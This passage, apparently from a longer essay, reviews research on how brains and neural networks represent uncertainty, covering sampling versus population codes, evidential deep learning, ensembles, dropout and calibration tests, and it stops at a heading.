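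*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Optimizing Experimental Design to Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes* (Kuo and Walker, 2026) examines one reason why experiments have not settled the matter. In the classic version of a population code, early sensory areas represent likelihoods and later areas add the prior. In sampling theories, the early areas represent posteriors, which already include the prior. If every tilt is equally common, as in many experiments, the likelihood and posterior have the same shape, so even a perfect recording could not distinguish the theories.

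Kuo and Walker confirmed this with existing recordings from the Allen Institute. They trained one neural network to decode likelihoods and another to decode posteriors, then compared their errors in 169 sessions. The average difference was 0.0024 ± 0.064, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.63). Both theories predict this result, so it does not favour either.

In one proposed experiment, the animal knows which of two contexts it is in, and different tilts are common in each. For faint stripes, two bell-shaped distributions with centres about 30 degrees apart and standard deviations of about 20 degrees worked best in simulations. Suppose the centres are at −15 and 15 degrees, and the animal's measurement of a pattern is 0 degrees with a standard deviation of 10. The likelihood is the same in both contexts, but the posterior is centred at −3 degrees in one and 3 degrees in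 the other. A population of neurons that represents posteriors should therefore respond differently to the same image in the two contexts. If the distributions were much further apart, the contexts would share too few patterns for a useful comparison.

In the simulations, the difference between the decoders was up to ten times smaller when the neurons represented posteriors than under the other theory, so an experiment would need a lot of data to show that real neurons represent posteriors. Even that result would not prove that the brain samples, because parametric codes can also represent posteriors.

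### One pattern of activity, two descriptions

Sampling and parametric codes may be compatible. Lange, Shivkumar and colleagues, in *Bayesian Encoding and Decoding as Distinct Perspectives on Neural Coding*, show mathematically that the same neural activity can fit both descriptions. Sampling theorists usually ask what the brain's internal model represents, such as the small edges that make up an image. Supporters of population codes usually ask instead what someone could infer from the neurons about a quantity the experimenter controls, such as the tilt of a striped pattern.

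In Lange and colleagues' model of the primary visual cortex, each neuron represents one small feature of the image, and its activity at any moment is part of a sample. Suppose a neuron fires in 75 out of 100 short intervals, which gives its feature a probability of 75%. But another part of the brain can also treat the neuron's average activity as evidence about the tilt of the whole pattern. When there are many samples, the best way to do so has the form

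log P(tilt) = a(tilt) + w₁(tilt) × r₁ + w₂(tilt) × r₂ + …,

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the neurons' average responses, the weights w determine how strongly each response supports each tilt, and a is a term that does not depend on the responses. This is a probabilistic population code for tilt, even though every neuron is sampling.

Only the averages appear in the formula. If a steady signal of 0.75 replaced the neuron's irregular firing, the distribution over tilts would be the same. In the simulations, distributions based on one or ten samples were wide and differed from run to run, but they became narrower and steadier as the samples accumulated. With enough samples, the remaining uncertainty about the tilt depends only on noise in the image and in the pathway that carries it to the cortex.

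The neurons' variability in this model therefore represents uncertainty about the features but not about the tilt. That makes the sampling hypothesis harder to test, because experimenters usually manipulate something like the tilt or direction of a pattern. Haefner and colleagues mention an unpublished analysis of a motion-sensitive visual area, in which neurons did not vary more when the velocity was more ambiguous. This seems to contradict the sampling hypothesis only if those neurons represent velocity, not simpler features from which the brain infers it.

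The result also limits what researchers can conclude from decoding tilt. Lange and colleagues point out that if each neuron represented only a single best guess about its feature, with no uncertainty, the population would still form the same kind of code for tilt. The monkey and human experiments could therefore succeed even if the brain had no distribution over the features in its internal model.

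*Sampling-based Bayesian inference in recurrent circuits of stochastic spiking neurons* describes another model, which combines the two kinds of code. The neurons' firing rates at each moment represent a distribution, and their irregular spikes draw a sample from it. The rates therefore represent the uncertainty before any particular spike occurs.

The claim that the brain's uncertainty consists in its noise is therefore incomplete unless we say what the uncertainty is about. In Lange and colleagues' model, the averages come from samples, so even uncertainty about tilt depends on variability. But a deterministic circuit that calculated the same averages directly would support the same distribution over tilts.

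Samples carry some information that averages lose. Suppose two edges are equally likely but cannot both be present, as when a drawing has two incompatible interpretations. Two sampling neurons would each fire half the time, but never together. Their averages would both be 0.5, the same as for two unrelated edges that are each present half the time. A parametric code would need something extra, such as a third neuron representing how likely the edges are to occur together. Many features would form many such pairs, so sampling may be an efficient way for a brain to keep track of them.

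## Estimating one's own ignorance: single networks, ensembles and added noise

The same probability can be well founded or a mere guess. A forecaster who gives rain a 50% chance may have fifty years of records to go on, or she may know nothing about the local weather. According to the self-measurement argument, a system can learn how unreliable it is only by watching its own answers vary. The argument is most plausible when a system has to tell whether its own probabilities are well founded or guesses.

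### Two coins

Suppose a gambler has two coins. She knows the first is fair. The second comes from a machine that makes coins whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and she has never seen this coin tossed. She should give heads a probability of 1/2 on a single toss of either coin.

With the fair coin, her probability of two heads in a row is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. With the machine's coin, a first head is evidence that the coin favours heads, which raises her probability of a second head to 2/3, so her probability of two heads in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

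The difference between 1/3 and 1/4 is 1/12, and it measures her ignorance of the coin's bias. If p is a coin's chance of heads, then

P(two heads) − P(heads)² = average of p² − (average of p)²,

where the averages run over the values that p might have. The right-hand side is the variance of p. It is zero for any coin whose bias she knows, including one that she knows lands heads 70% of the time, since 0.49 − 0.49 = 0. Her doubt about the fair coin's next toss is purely aleatoric, but part of her doubt about the other coin's is epistemic.

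A deterministic program can keep this measure up to date by storing only the numbers of heads and tails it has received. After h heads and t tails, n tosses in all, Bayes' rule gives the variance of p as

(h + 1)(t + 1) / ((n + 2)²(n + 3)).

This is 1/12, or 0.083, before any tosses. It falls to 0.019 after ten tosses with five heads, and to 0.00025 after a thousand with five hundred heads. The program always gives the same answer for the same counts, so there are no differing answers to compare, but it still contains an exact measure of how much it has left to learn about the coin.

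A defender of the argument can reply that the coin example is too simple. A neural network that classifies photographs may have millions of adjustable weights on the links between its units. An exact Bayesian calculation would have to consider every possible setting of these weights and how well each one fits the data. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) describes this calculation as intractable. Perhaps a network that cannot do it has to rely on variation instead.

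### Training a network to output its own ignorance

Evidential deep learning is meant to avoid both the calculation and the variation. An ordinary network that predicts coin tosses outputs one number, the probability of heads, which would be 1/2 for both of the gambler's coins. An evidential network outputs two numbers, one for heads and one for tails. Each is one more than the number of heads or tails that would justify the same belief about the coin's bias. So (1, 1) represents complete ignorance of the bias, and (501, 501) represents what one would know after a thousand evenly divided tosses. For photographs with ten possible labels, the network outputs ten such numbers.

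Researchers often use the total of these numbers to measure epistemic uncertainty, and a low total means great ignorance. But Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, found no consensus on the measure, since others use a variance or a quantity based on entropy. The method is attractive because it is fast: it needs only one network and one calculation per photograph. It has also done well at picking out inputs unlike the training data.

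It is difficult to train a network to report its own ignorance. Training adjusts the network's weights to improve its score on examples, so it will learn to report its ignorance accurately only if doing so earns the best score. For ordinary probabilities, some scoring rules do reward honest reports. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster expects her best score when she reports the probability she believes. Under one proper rule, her penalty is −ln(q), where q is the probability she gave to what happened. If she thinks rain has a 30% chance, she expects a penalty of 0.61 for reporting 30% and 0.69 for reporting 50%.

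Scoring reports on a single toss cannot reward honesty about ignorance in the same way. Suppose an expert knows that a coin is fair and a novice knows nothing about its bias. A judge asks each of them how likely every possible bias is, tosses the coin once, and scores their reports. Both think heads and tails are equally likely, so any given report has the same expected score for both of them. If honesty gives the expert the best expected score, the novice also does best by claiming to know that the coin is fair.

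The scores that evidential methods use have this defect. Some methods apply the penalty to the network's average probability of heads. The outputs (1, 1) and (501, 501) then both incur a penalty of 0.69 on every toss, so the tosses don't favour either output. Other methods calculate the penalty for each possible bias and average the results. The output (1, 1) then incurs 1.00 and (501, 501) only 0.694, so certainty about the bias lowers the penalty even when the network has received hardly any data.

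Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman made the basic criticism in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022), which showed that the scores then in use did not reward a network for representing its ignorance faithfully. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), they argued that no score seems able to do for this kind of output what proper scoring rules do for ordinary probabilities.

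To stop the network from becoming too certain, designers usually add a term to the score that pulls its output back towards (1, 1). Shen and colleagues worked out where this compromise ends up. If λ is the strength of the pull and ν is 1/λ, the best possible output for a fair coin is

(1 + ν/2, 1 + ν/2).

The number of tosses does not appear in the formula. If a designer sets λ to 0.1, ν is 10 and the output is (6, 6), which is correct after ten tosses with five heads. The network would give the same output after a million tosses, and the variance of p would still be 0.019. Bengs and his co-authors required in 2022 that a network's epistemic uncertainty fall as data accumulate and vanish in the limit, and this network meets neither requirement.

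The theorem assumes that training finds the best possible score, which real training may not do. But it covers a wide range of evidential methods, including several that are mathematically equivalent although their inventors justified them in different ways. One variant, whose score has the same fixed target, estimates how many training examples resemble the new input and builds its output from that number.

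Jürgens and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for predictions of categories, measurements and counts. The three critics from 2022 are among her co-authors, so her paper is not an independent check on theirs. Shen's group, however, had no authors in common with them.

Jürgens and colleagues explain evidential networks' strong test results by pointing out that many of the tests require only relative uncertainty. To pick out the unfamiliar photographs in a pile, a network just has to give them higher uncertainty values than the rest, even if the values themselves are meaningless. Shen and colleagues conclude that evidential networks are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs than as measures of what a network has learned.

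### Comparing several networks

Shen and colleagues trace the failure to the assumption that there is only one network to consider. Many different networks usually fit the same training set, and how much they disagree about an input indicates how poorly the data determine the answer. Developers can make this comparison with an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task, typically with different random starting weights. Training pushes the networks towards the same answer where examples are plentiful, but their answers can depend on their starting weights where there are few examples or none.

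Suppose five networks give the fair coin probabilities of heads very close to 0.5, but give the machine's coin 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The average is about 0.5 for both coins, but the variance of the five probabilities for the machine's coin is 0.08, close to the gambler's 1/12. The average of their squares is 0.33, very close to the correct probability of two heads.

Another way to make the networks differ is the bootstrap, which gives each network its own version of the data. From a set of ten coin tosses, for example, a developer makes each version by drawing ten tosses at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some tosses then appear more than once and others not at all. If each network learns the frequency of heads in its own version, the variance between the networks' estimates is 0.25/n for n tosses split evenly between heads and tails.

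| Tosses (half of them heads) | Exact calculation | Bootstrap ensemble | Evidential network (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 0.0024 | 0.0025 | 0.019 |
| 10,000 | 0.000025 | 0.000025 | 0.019 |

The ensemble's disagreement shrinks at about the right rate, which the evidential network's output cannot do. Jürgens and colleagues judge evidential methods by a related comparison. They check whether the evidential network's distribution matches how much an ordinary network's prediction would vary if it were retrained from scratch on many data sets of the same size.

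But members of an ensemble can agree when they should not. If a coin lands heads on its first two tosses, every bootstrap version of the data consists of two heads. Every member then estimates the probability of heads as 1, so their variance is zero. The exact calculation gives heads a probability of 3/4 with a standard deviation of 0.19. Larger networks can share mistakes in the same way. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, all five networks may rely on the grass and make the same mistake about a cow on a beach.

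### Whether the differences have to come from chance

An ensemble estimates its ignorance from the variation among its networks' answers to the same question. Once training is over, the same photograph produces the same five probabilities and the same variance every time. The ensemble as a whole is therefore a deterministic system without internal variability, yet it contains an estimate of its own ignorance, so ensembles give the self-measurement argument less support than they seem to.

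The critic could appeal to the random numbers used in training. But a developer who saved those numbers could use them to train an identical ensemble. The ensemble also no longer needs them once it is trained, whereas the walker's brain kept drawing on the surgeon's recording.

A fixed rule can also create the differences. Someone could divide the training data into five parts and leave out a different part for each network. For the coin, a program could take the values of p from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and use Bayes' rule to weight each value by how well it fits the tosses. This amounts to an ensemble of 101 simple models, none drawn at random. Before any tosses, its variance is 0.085, compared with 0.083 for the exact calculation.

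Once an ensemble has been trained, a single deterministic network can take its place. Shen and colleagues trained an evidential network to imitate a bootstrap ensemble, so that one calculation reproduced what the ensemble's disagreement would have shown. The network did better than existing evidential methods on the usual tests. Training the ensemble first takes extra computation.

### Learning from pairs of outcomes

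Scoring the novice on pairs of tosses can reward her for admitting her ignorance, which scoring her on single tosses could not. In *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), Daniel Johnson and colleagues proposed training one network on pairs of independent outcomes for the same input.

Suppose an engineer has many stamped coins, which are fair, and many unstamped coins from the machine, and tosses each coin twice. The network receives a picture of each coin and must give probabilities for the four possible results. For the unstamped coins, giving each result a probability of 1/4 leads to an average penalty of 1.39, while giving 1/3 to two heads, 1/3 to two tails and 1/6 to each mixed result lowers the penalty to 1.33. The correct probabilities now get the best score, and subtracting 1/4 from 1/3 gives a measure of the network's ignorance of an unstamped coin's bias.

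The title of Johnson and colleagues' paper refers to another description of their method, in which the network "cheats" by seeing one outcome before it predicts the other. Someone who already knows a coin's bias can't predict a toss any better after seeing another one. For a network that doesn't know the bias, seeing one head raises the probability of a second from 1/2 to 2/3, and the size of that change indicates how much the network didn't know about the bias.

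This method measures the network's own ignorance, so two networks can get different results for the same coins. Suppose half of a batch of coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%, and a tiny scratch distinguishes them. A network too small to detect the scratch would do best to give heads a probability of 0.5 and two heads in a row a probability of (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, a difference of 0.41 − 0.5² = 0.16. A larger network that detected the scratch would give one group probabilities of 0.9 and 0.81, and the difference would be 0.81 − 0.9² = 0.

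Johnson and colleagues proved that a network which uses the extra outcome exactly when it helps is also second-order calibrated. This means, roughly, that across inputs the network treats alike, its estimated variance matches the actual variance of the true probabilities. In experiments with ambiguous images, artificial language data and a navigation task, their method estimated networks' ignorance more accurately than earlier techniques.

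Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues extended the idea in their 2024 paper *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*. Ordinary calibration compares a single probability with a frequency, while higher-order calibration compares the whole predicted distribution of chances with the actual one. If a system predicts that half the coins in a group land heads 20% of the time and the other half 80% of the time, that must be true of the group. The paper shows how to achieve and check this using several independent outcomes for each input. The test also applies to ensembles, so it can catch an ensemble whose members agree too much.

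Two tosses per coin are not always enough for such a check. In another group of coins, half might land heads 21.1% of the time and the other half 78.9%. The probabilities of heads in this group have the same mean and variance as those of the machine's coins, so a third of all pairs of tosses give two heads in both groups. Four tosses per coin can distinguish the groups, because 20% of the machine's coins would give exactly two heads, compared with only 16.7% of the others.

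The main drawback of these methods is that they need more than one outcome for the same input. Several doctors can label the same scan, but tomorrow's weather happens only once, and many data sets have one label per example. The guarantees also hold only on average, over inputs like those in training. In Young's example of the hidden coin, a learner had data from only one region, so pairs of outcomes would not have helped it in the other region either.

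Even this network learns from different answers to the same question, as a defender of the self-measurement argument might point out. But those answers come from the world, and the network only has to record them, without ever comparing answers of its own.

### Why variation is not enough

Dropout provides variation without training several networks. At each training step, a program switches off randomly chosen units, often half of them, so that no unit relies too heavily on any other. Normally all the units stay on after training. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2016), Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed continuing to switch units off during use. The same photograph then gets a different answer on each run, and they treated the spread of the answers as an estimate of the network's uncertainty. This is the machine learning method closest to what the self-measurement argument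 describes.

Ian Osband objected in the same year, in *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, that the spread need not shrink as data accumulate. For example, suppose a very simple network has to learn the constant temperature of a room from readings that average 20 degrees. It has 100 units, each adding a fixed amount to the output when on. Dropout switches off each unit with probability 1/2, and the network doubles the contributions of the remaining units to compensate.

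The network learns by minimising its average squared error. If its average output is s, the part of the error that depends on the weights is

(20 − s)² + s²/100,

where s²/100 is the variance that dropout adds. The error is smallest when s is about 19.8, and the outputs then have a standard deviation of 19.8/10, or about 2 degrees. This holds for ten readings and for a million, provided that they average 20. If the thermometer's errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree, a competent statistician would put her uncertainty about the room at 0.32 degrees after ten readings and 0.001 degrees after a million.

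With 400 units instead of 100, the dropout spread would be about 1 degree. The spread depends on the network's size and dropout rate, which are unrelated to how much anyone has learned about the room, so it is almost useless as a measure of the network's ignorance.

Defenders of dropout reply that the rate should not be fixed. In *Concrete Dropout* (2017), Gal, Jiri Hron and Alex Kendall described a method that learns the dropout rate along with the weights and can lower it as more data arrive. This answers Osband's objection in principle. In the room example, a rate of about 2.4% would give the correct spread of 0.32 degrees after ten readings, and after a thousand readings the correct rate would be 0.025%.

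The reply helps dropout more than it helps the self-measurement argument. If the rate has to change with the data, then the rate and the weights together already contain the information about how much the network has learned. For the network in the example, anyone could calculate the spread from the rate and weights without switching off any units. That calculation may be too hard for a large network, and running the network many times is then a practical way to find the spread. But the uncertainty found this way is correct only because training had already set the rate and weights correctly.

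### Random noise before learning

A study by Jeonghwan Cheon and Se-Bum Paik, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026, uses randomness at a different stage, before a network has received any real data. An earlier version, *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration* (Cheon and Paik, 2024), begins with the observation that untrained networks are already overconfident. Random starting weights favour some answers over others, so a network that has learned nothing may still give one label a high probability.

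Cheon and Paik trained simple networks, with two to six layers and 256 units in each hidden layer, to sort small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, into ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks. Before this training, they fed the networks inputs made of random numbers, each paired with a random label. The program drew new inputs and labels at every step, so the networks could learn only that the inputs did not predict the labels.

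This kind of training still changes a network's confidence. When labels are assigned at random from ten options, a network that gives one label a probability of 90% receives an average penalty of 4.06 under the usual logarithmic rule, whereas one that gives each label 10% receives 2.30. In the experiments, accuracy stayed at chance while the penalty fell, and the networks' confidence dropped towards 10% for every kind of input.

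Cheon and Paik then trained the networks on real photographs, using 1,000 for the main analysis and between 500 and 32,000 in other tests. They compared ten networks that had started with noise and ten that had not. Average confidence was well above accuracy in the networks that had not started with noise. In those that had, the gap was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.13), although a test on ten networks could easily miss a small gap.

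Cheon and Paik also measured calibration error, the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. The networks that had started with noise had a lower error at every training set size and every depth. The benefit was greatest for deep networks with little data, where overconfidence is normally worst. It remained when they compared networks with the same accuracy, so it was not just a side effect of better learning.

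The networks that had started with noise were also less confident about unfamiliar material. On 10,000 photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten categories, their confidence stayed closer to 10%, the right level for a pure guess. Their confidence was also a better guide to which photographs were unfamiliar.

This method uses randomness only during training. The trained network is deterministic, so it gives the same photograph the same confidence every time.

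KAIST, the university where Cheon and Paik did the work, suggests in its press release *AI Learns to Say "I'm Not Sure"* (2026) that the method could help AI distinguish what it knows from what it does not. The experiments show only that a network's confidence can match its accuracy better and fall on unfamiliar photographs. The network still outputs a single set of probabilities for each input, so it would give heads 50% for both of the gambler's coins, with no indication of which coin it had more to learn about. Cheon and Paik acknowledge that they tested simple tasks and small networks, not systems on the scale of large language models.

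### Random silencing in artificial vision

Another study, published in *Patterns* in October 2026, found a benefit from dropout. Its earlier version, *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models* (Greco, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2025), is about feedback, the signals that higher visual areas in the brain send back to lower ones. Many artificial vision systems lack these connections, and earlier experiments that added them had mixed results. The researchers wondered whether feedback helps only in a system whose units are unreliable, as neurons are.

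They trained 40 networks on 50,000 photographs from the same collection that Cheon and Paik used. Each network had three layers and processed a photograph in ten steps, making a new prediction at each step. Half of the networks had feedback connections from the top layer to the bottom one. Half of the networks with feedback and half of those without it also had dropout, which silenced each unit with 50% probability at each step during training. All the networks, with or without feedback, had about 1.6 million weights. On 10,000 new photographs, all four groups were about 70% accurate.

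Greco and colleagues then made the photographs harder to recognise. In one test they added random noise to between 5% and 95% of the pixels, with fresh noise at every step. In another they changed each pixel slightly in the direction most likely to cause a mistake. Networks with both feedback and dropout held up best in both tests as the disturbance grew. Without dropout, feedback made networks less accurate on the noisy photographs, though it helped when the deliberate changes were strong. Greco had expected feedback alone to be enough, according to idw's press release on the study, *Brain research* (2026). Maier adds in *Feedback Needs Noise* (2026) that the researchers later extended the work to a collection with 100 categories.

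Their explanation is that dropout stops units from depending too much on each other but makes the network's activity less orderly, and that feedback restores the order. In networks with feedback, the combined activity in the bottom layer resembled the signals from above more than those from the photograph, and dropout strengthened this effect.

Greco and colleagues measured a network's uncertainty at every step by calculating the entropy of its ten probabilities, which is 3.3 bits if all the labels are equally likely and zero if one label is certain. They stopped the network as soon as its entropy fell below a threshold, and chose the threshold that gave the best balance of speed and accuracy. Networks with feedback and dropout were about twice as fast as those with neither, but their accuracy was roughly 10% lower. The best thresholds for the networks with both were also the highest. Greco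 and colleagues call this a more "cautious" strategy, which is surprising because a higher threshold lets a network answer while its probabilities are still more evenly spread.

As in the study by Cheon and Paik, the random silencing happened during training. The entropy that determined when to stop was calculated from a single set of probabilities at each step, so the researchers didn't have to run the network repeatedly and compare its answers. The study measured how often the networks were right, but not how well they estimated their own reliability. A network that recognises more of the noisy photographs may still be overconfident about the ones it gets wrong. To find out, the researchers would have to compare confidence with accuracy at each level of noise.

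## What separates a genuine uncertainty estimate from an apparent one

A system can be well calibrated without having weighed any evidence about the question, and a system that really is uncertain can still be badly calibrated.

### Calibration and the copied forecast

Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days. Anna forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day. Beth studies the weather charts and forecasts 90% on 50 of the days, and it rains on 45 of them. She forecasts 10% on the other 50, and it rains on 5. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Beth's forecasts help people decide which days to carry an umbrella.

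Their mean squared errors show the difference. This score is the squared gap between forecast and outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), averaged over all the days. Anna's gap is always 0.5, so her score is 0.25. Beth's gap is 0.1 on 90 days and 0.9 on the other ten, so her score is (90 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81)/100, or 0.09. Beth's calibration and her ability to tell wet days from dry ones both reduce her error.

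Carl copies Beth's bulletin every morning, so his score is also 0.09, and any formula that uses only forecasts and outcomes gives them the same result. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) raises the possibility that a language model could likewise be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, without having that person's beliefs.

We can tell Carl from Beth by changing the bulletins. Suppose someone shuffles them so that each morning Carl receives Beth's forecast for some other day. He now says 90% on 50 days, of which only about 25 are wet, and his score rises to about 0.41, which is worse than Anna's. Beth's score stays at 0.09 because her forecasts depend on the charts, not the bulletins.

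Carl may still have been uncertain about the rain, despite the prank. If someone had shuffled Beth's charts, her forecasts would have failed too. Carl's evidence is Beth's word, and most people form their views about tomorrow's weather in much the same way. If he carries an umbrella on the 90% days and leaves it at home on the others, his uncertainty about rain seems as real as hers. But he has no idea how well he could forecast by himself. Someone who repeated Beth's figure without letting it affect anything else he did would be more like the telephone recording that says "I am not sure".

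Calibration is not necessary for uncertainty either. *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer* (Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues, 2024) describes a pedestrian who has only crossed city streets. On a country road, where cars go faster, she may badly misjudge the risk. She has still weighed the possibilities, but using a false assumption about how fast cars usually go.

### Responding to uncertainty or to its cause

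Anna's forecasts ignore the evidence, so we might require that a genuine uncertainty estimate respond to it. That rules out her forecasts and the display that somebody fixed at 0.30, but some doubtful cases still meet the requirement.

A distance gauge that always puts a margin of 10% on either side of its reading gives only an apparent uncertainty estimate. It shows 9 to 11 metres for a reading of 10, and 13.5 to 16.5 for a reading of 15. The margin changes with the evidence, but it adds no information to the reading. Lippl and colleagues, who give this example, conclude that no experiment could distinguish such a margin from a plain reading to which a later process adds the 10% margin. An uncertainty estimate is testable only if it can vary while the best guess stays the same.

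An apparent uncertainty estimate may represent something else. A pedestrian who waits longer for cars to pass at night could be unsure of their speed, or she could simply have learned to be careful in the dark. Both explanations predict the same behaviour as long as darkness is the only thing that makes her estimates of speed worse.

Lippl and colleagues suggest testing whether an uncertainty estimate stays the same when different causes produce the same amount of uncertainty, a property they call source invariance. Suppose the pedestrian's estimate of a car's speed is typically off by 5 km/h on both a dry night and a rainy afternoon. On a rainy night, it is off by about 7 km/h if the two sources of error are independent. A state that represents her uncertainty should be the same on the dry night and the rainy afternoon, and higher on the rainy night. A state that represents darkness would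 differ between the dry night and the rainy afternoon. The uncertainty estimate should also be specific to one feature, so that she can be sure of a car's distance but unsure of its speed. Otherwise, it might be a general state of alarm.

Source invariance comes in degrees. For example, a system might enter the same state in rain and in darkness but not in fog. Each additional unrelated cause that produces the same state makes it harder to explain that state as a response to something other than uncertainty.

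### How neuroscientists test for represented uncertainty

Walker and colleagues divide experiments on the brain into two kinds. A correlational study tests whether brain activity changes with something that ought to make people uncertain. Walker and colleagues cite one in which Vilares and colleagues asked people to judge where the centre of a cloud of dots was. The centre is harder to judge when the dots are more scattered, and activity in the early visual cortex rose with the scatter. But a region that responded only to the scatter, whatever people were trying to judge, would show the same rise.

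Walker and colleagues use four criteria to judge whether activity represents uncertainty. The activity should change when the uncertainty changes (sensitivity), even when the experimenter holds a related feature constant (specificity). It should not change with other features when the uncertainty stays the same (invariance), and it should affect behaviour (functionality).

Some correlational studies show much more than sensitivity. Bang and colleagues increased the difficulty of a judgment about moving dots by weakening the motion and by bringing its direction closer to the boundary between two categories. The signal they had found still followed uncertainty when they held either factor constant. Michael and colleagues had people sort objects sometimes by shape and sometimes by colour, and found a signal that followed uncertainty about whichever feature people were sorting by.

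The other kind of study, called code-driven, begins with an assumption about how neurons represent a feature, as the experiments on decoded tilt did. The advantage is that researchers can hold the picture constant and check whether the remaining variation in decoded uncertainty still predicts what the subject does. If it does, the picture's contrast cannot explain the result.

Lippl and colleagues object to the 2020 experiment with macaques on the grounds that a monkey may see the same faint stripes as slightly fainter on one trial than on another. Its visual cortex could represent that impression of contrast, and a later area could work out the uncertainty from it. Walker and colleagues add that attention might affect both the decoded uncertainty and the behaviour. Varying several causes of uncertainty in the same experiment would help to exclude these explanations.

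Code-driven studies also limit their search for uncertainty to the neurons that represent the feature itself. Correlational studies can find it elsewhere, often in areas more closely involved in decisions, such as the prefrontal cortex. Geurts and colleagues combined the approaches. They decoded uncertainty about tilt from the visual cortex, then found prefrontal activity that varied with it, as one would expect if the rest of the brain had access to that uncertainty.

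Researchers have tested functionality much more often for population codes than for sampling codes, so there is less evidence that the variability of neural activity guides behaviour than that the pattern of activity on a single trial does.

### A cautious organism with two sensors

If function is the important criterion, an uncertainty estimate may be genuine whenever it affects what a system does. *Is perception probabilistic?* offers a case against this view. The paper is a debate between Janneke Jehee and Rachel Denison, who think that perception represents probabilities, and Dobromir Rahnev and Ned Block, who doubt it.

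The sceptics imagine a single-celled organism with two sensors. One sensor measures a chemical that a food gives off. The other measures a different chemical, which happens to be more concentrated in places where the food sensor is more precise. The organism swims forward whenever the sum of the two signals exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 10. With a food signal of 7, the organism approaches if the second signal is 4 and stays put if it is 2. An observer could describe the organism as approaching only when it is sure there is food. But the second sensor may have evolved to find a different food, and its connection with precision may be a coincidence.

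The observer's description does not fit other combinations of signals. If the food signal is 2 and the other signal is 9, the total is 11 and the organism swims forward, even though a precise measurement of very little food should keep it away. The organism adds the second signal to the first, whereas an uncertain forager would use the second to decide how far to trust the first.

Rahnev and Block use the organism to distinguish two claims about perception. The weak claim is that, in a particular task, behaviour depends on both the average and the spread of a distribution that an experimenter has calculated. This is true of the organism, and they cite a study in which even pea plants responded to the variability of nutrients in the soil. The strong claim is that the brain itself assigns probabilities to everything it might be perceiving, and that these obey the laws of probability. The sceptics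 think the evidence so far supports only the weak claim. They also doubt that the strong claim can be true, because people constantly learn to recognise new kinds of things, such as mobile phones, and nobody has explained how a brain could assign probabilities across an open-ended list.

Jehee and Denison defend an intermediate definition, on which neurons represent a distribution if it can be calculated from their activity and later stages of the brain use that information when a task requires it. They think the human and monkey experiments meet this standard. But they concede that most of the evidence concerns a single number for the distribution's spread, and that the rest of the distribution might never leave the visual system.

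The difference matters when a distribution has two peaks. Suppose a fisherman knows that a fish is equally likely to be ten metres to his left or ten metres to his right. The average position is straight ahead, with a standard deviation of ten metres, but he should not cast his net there because the fish is to one side. If his brain passed on only the average and standard deviation, he could not rule out the position straight ahead.

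Rahnev and Block favour a simpler view, in which perception delivers one interpretation, such as "green apple", with separate values for how uncertain the colour is and how uncertain it is that the object is an apple. They doubt that these values are probabilities, but they don't deny that people represent and use their uncertainty. A state can represent how far off an answer may be without belonging to a full probability distribution, so a genuine uncertainty estimate doesn't require one.

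### Transfer to a new task

Maloney and Mamassian (2009) argue in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception* that near-perfect performance on a single task is weak evidence of probabilistic reasoning. They show that a process that barely resembles such reasoning can combine cues almost perfectly. For example, someone might learn by trial and error how much to trust sight and touch at each level of light, and end up with the ideal weights without representing her uncertainty.

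Lippl and colleagues make the problem more general. Suppose a pedestrian represents her uncertainty by a number *a* and estimates a car's speed by the rule

estimate = (*a* × usual speed + measured speed) / (1 + *a*).

A driver might estimate another car's speed by averaging how fast it seems to be going with how fast cars usually go on that road, giving the usual speed *a* times as much weight. If cars usually go at 50 km/h and this one seems to be going at 70, she estimates 60 when *a* is 1 and 55 when *a* is 3. This may just be a rule of thumb that she finds useful, but it is also exactly what Bayes' rule prescribes if the errors in her measurements have a variance *a* times as large as the variance in the speeds of cars. Almost any sensible behaviour in one task fits some set of probabilistic assumptions, so finding such a fit is little evidence that a system is representing uncertainty.

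A second task can help, because a reasoner who has a probability can use it for a new purpose without more practice. Maloney and Mamassian call such tests transfer criteria. Lippl and colleagues propose an experiment in which people look at faint stripes and decide whether an arrow is turned clockwise or anticlockwise from them. Suppose a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong answer earns none, and declining to answer earns 6. Someone who thinks there is a 35% chance that the arrow is turned clockwise should say "anticlockwise", which earns 6.5 points on average.

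The experimenter now removes the option of declining and awards 30 points for a correct "clockwise" but still 10 for a correct "anticlockwise". The same person should switch to "clockwise", because its expected score is 0.35 × 30 = 10.5 points, compared with 0.65 × 10 = 6.5 for "anticlockwise". She practises the new scheme only on clear patterns, where she is never in doubt, and then sees the faint ones. If she switches at the right level of doubt straight away, she cannot have learned to do so from practice. Someone who had only learned to decline when the stripes were faint would have no basis for deciding when to switch.

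The single-celled organism fails any test of this kind because it has only one response. The rain program passes a simple version of the test if it can multiply its 0.30 probability of rain by the damage the rain would do. Neither result depends on whether the system's answers vary.

### A network that passes by copying

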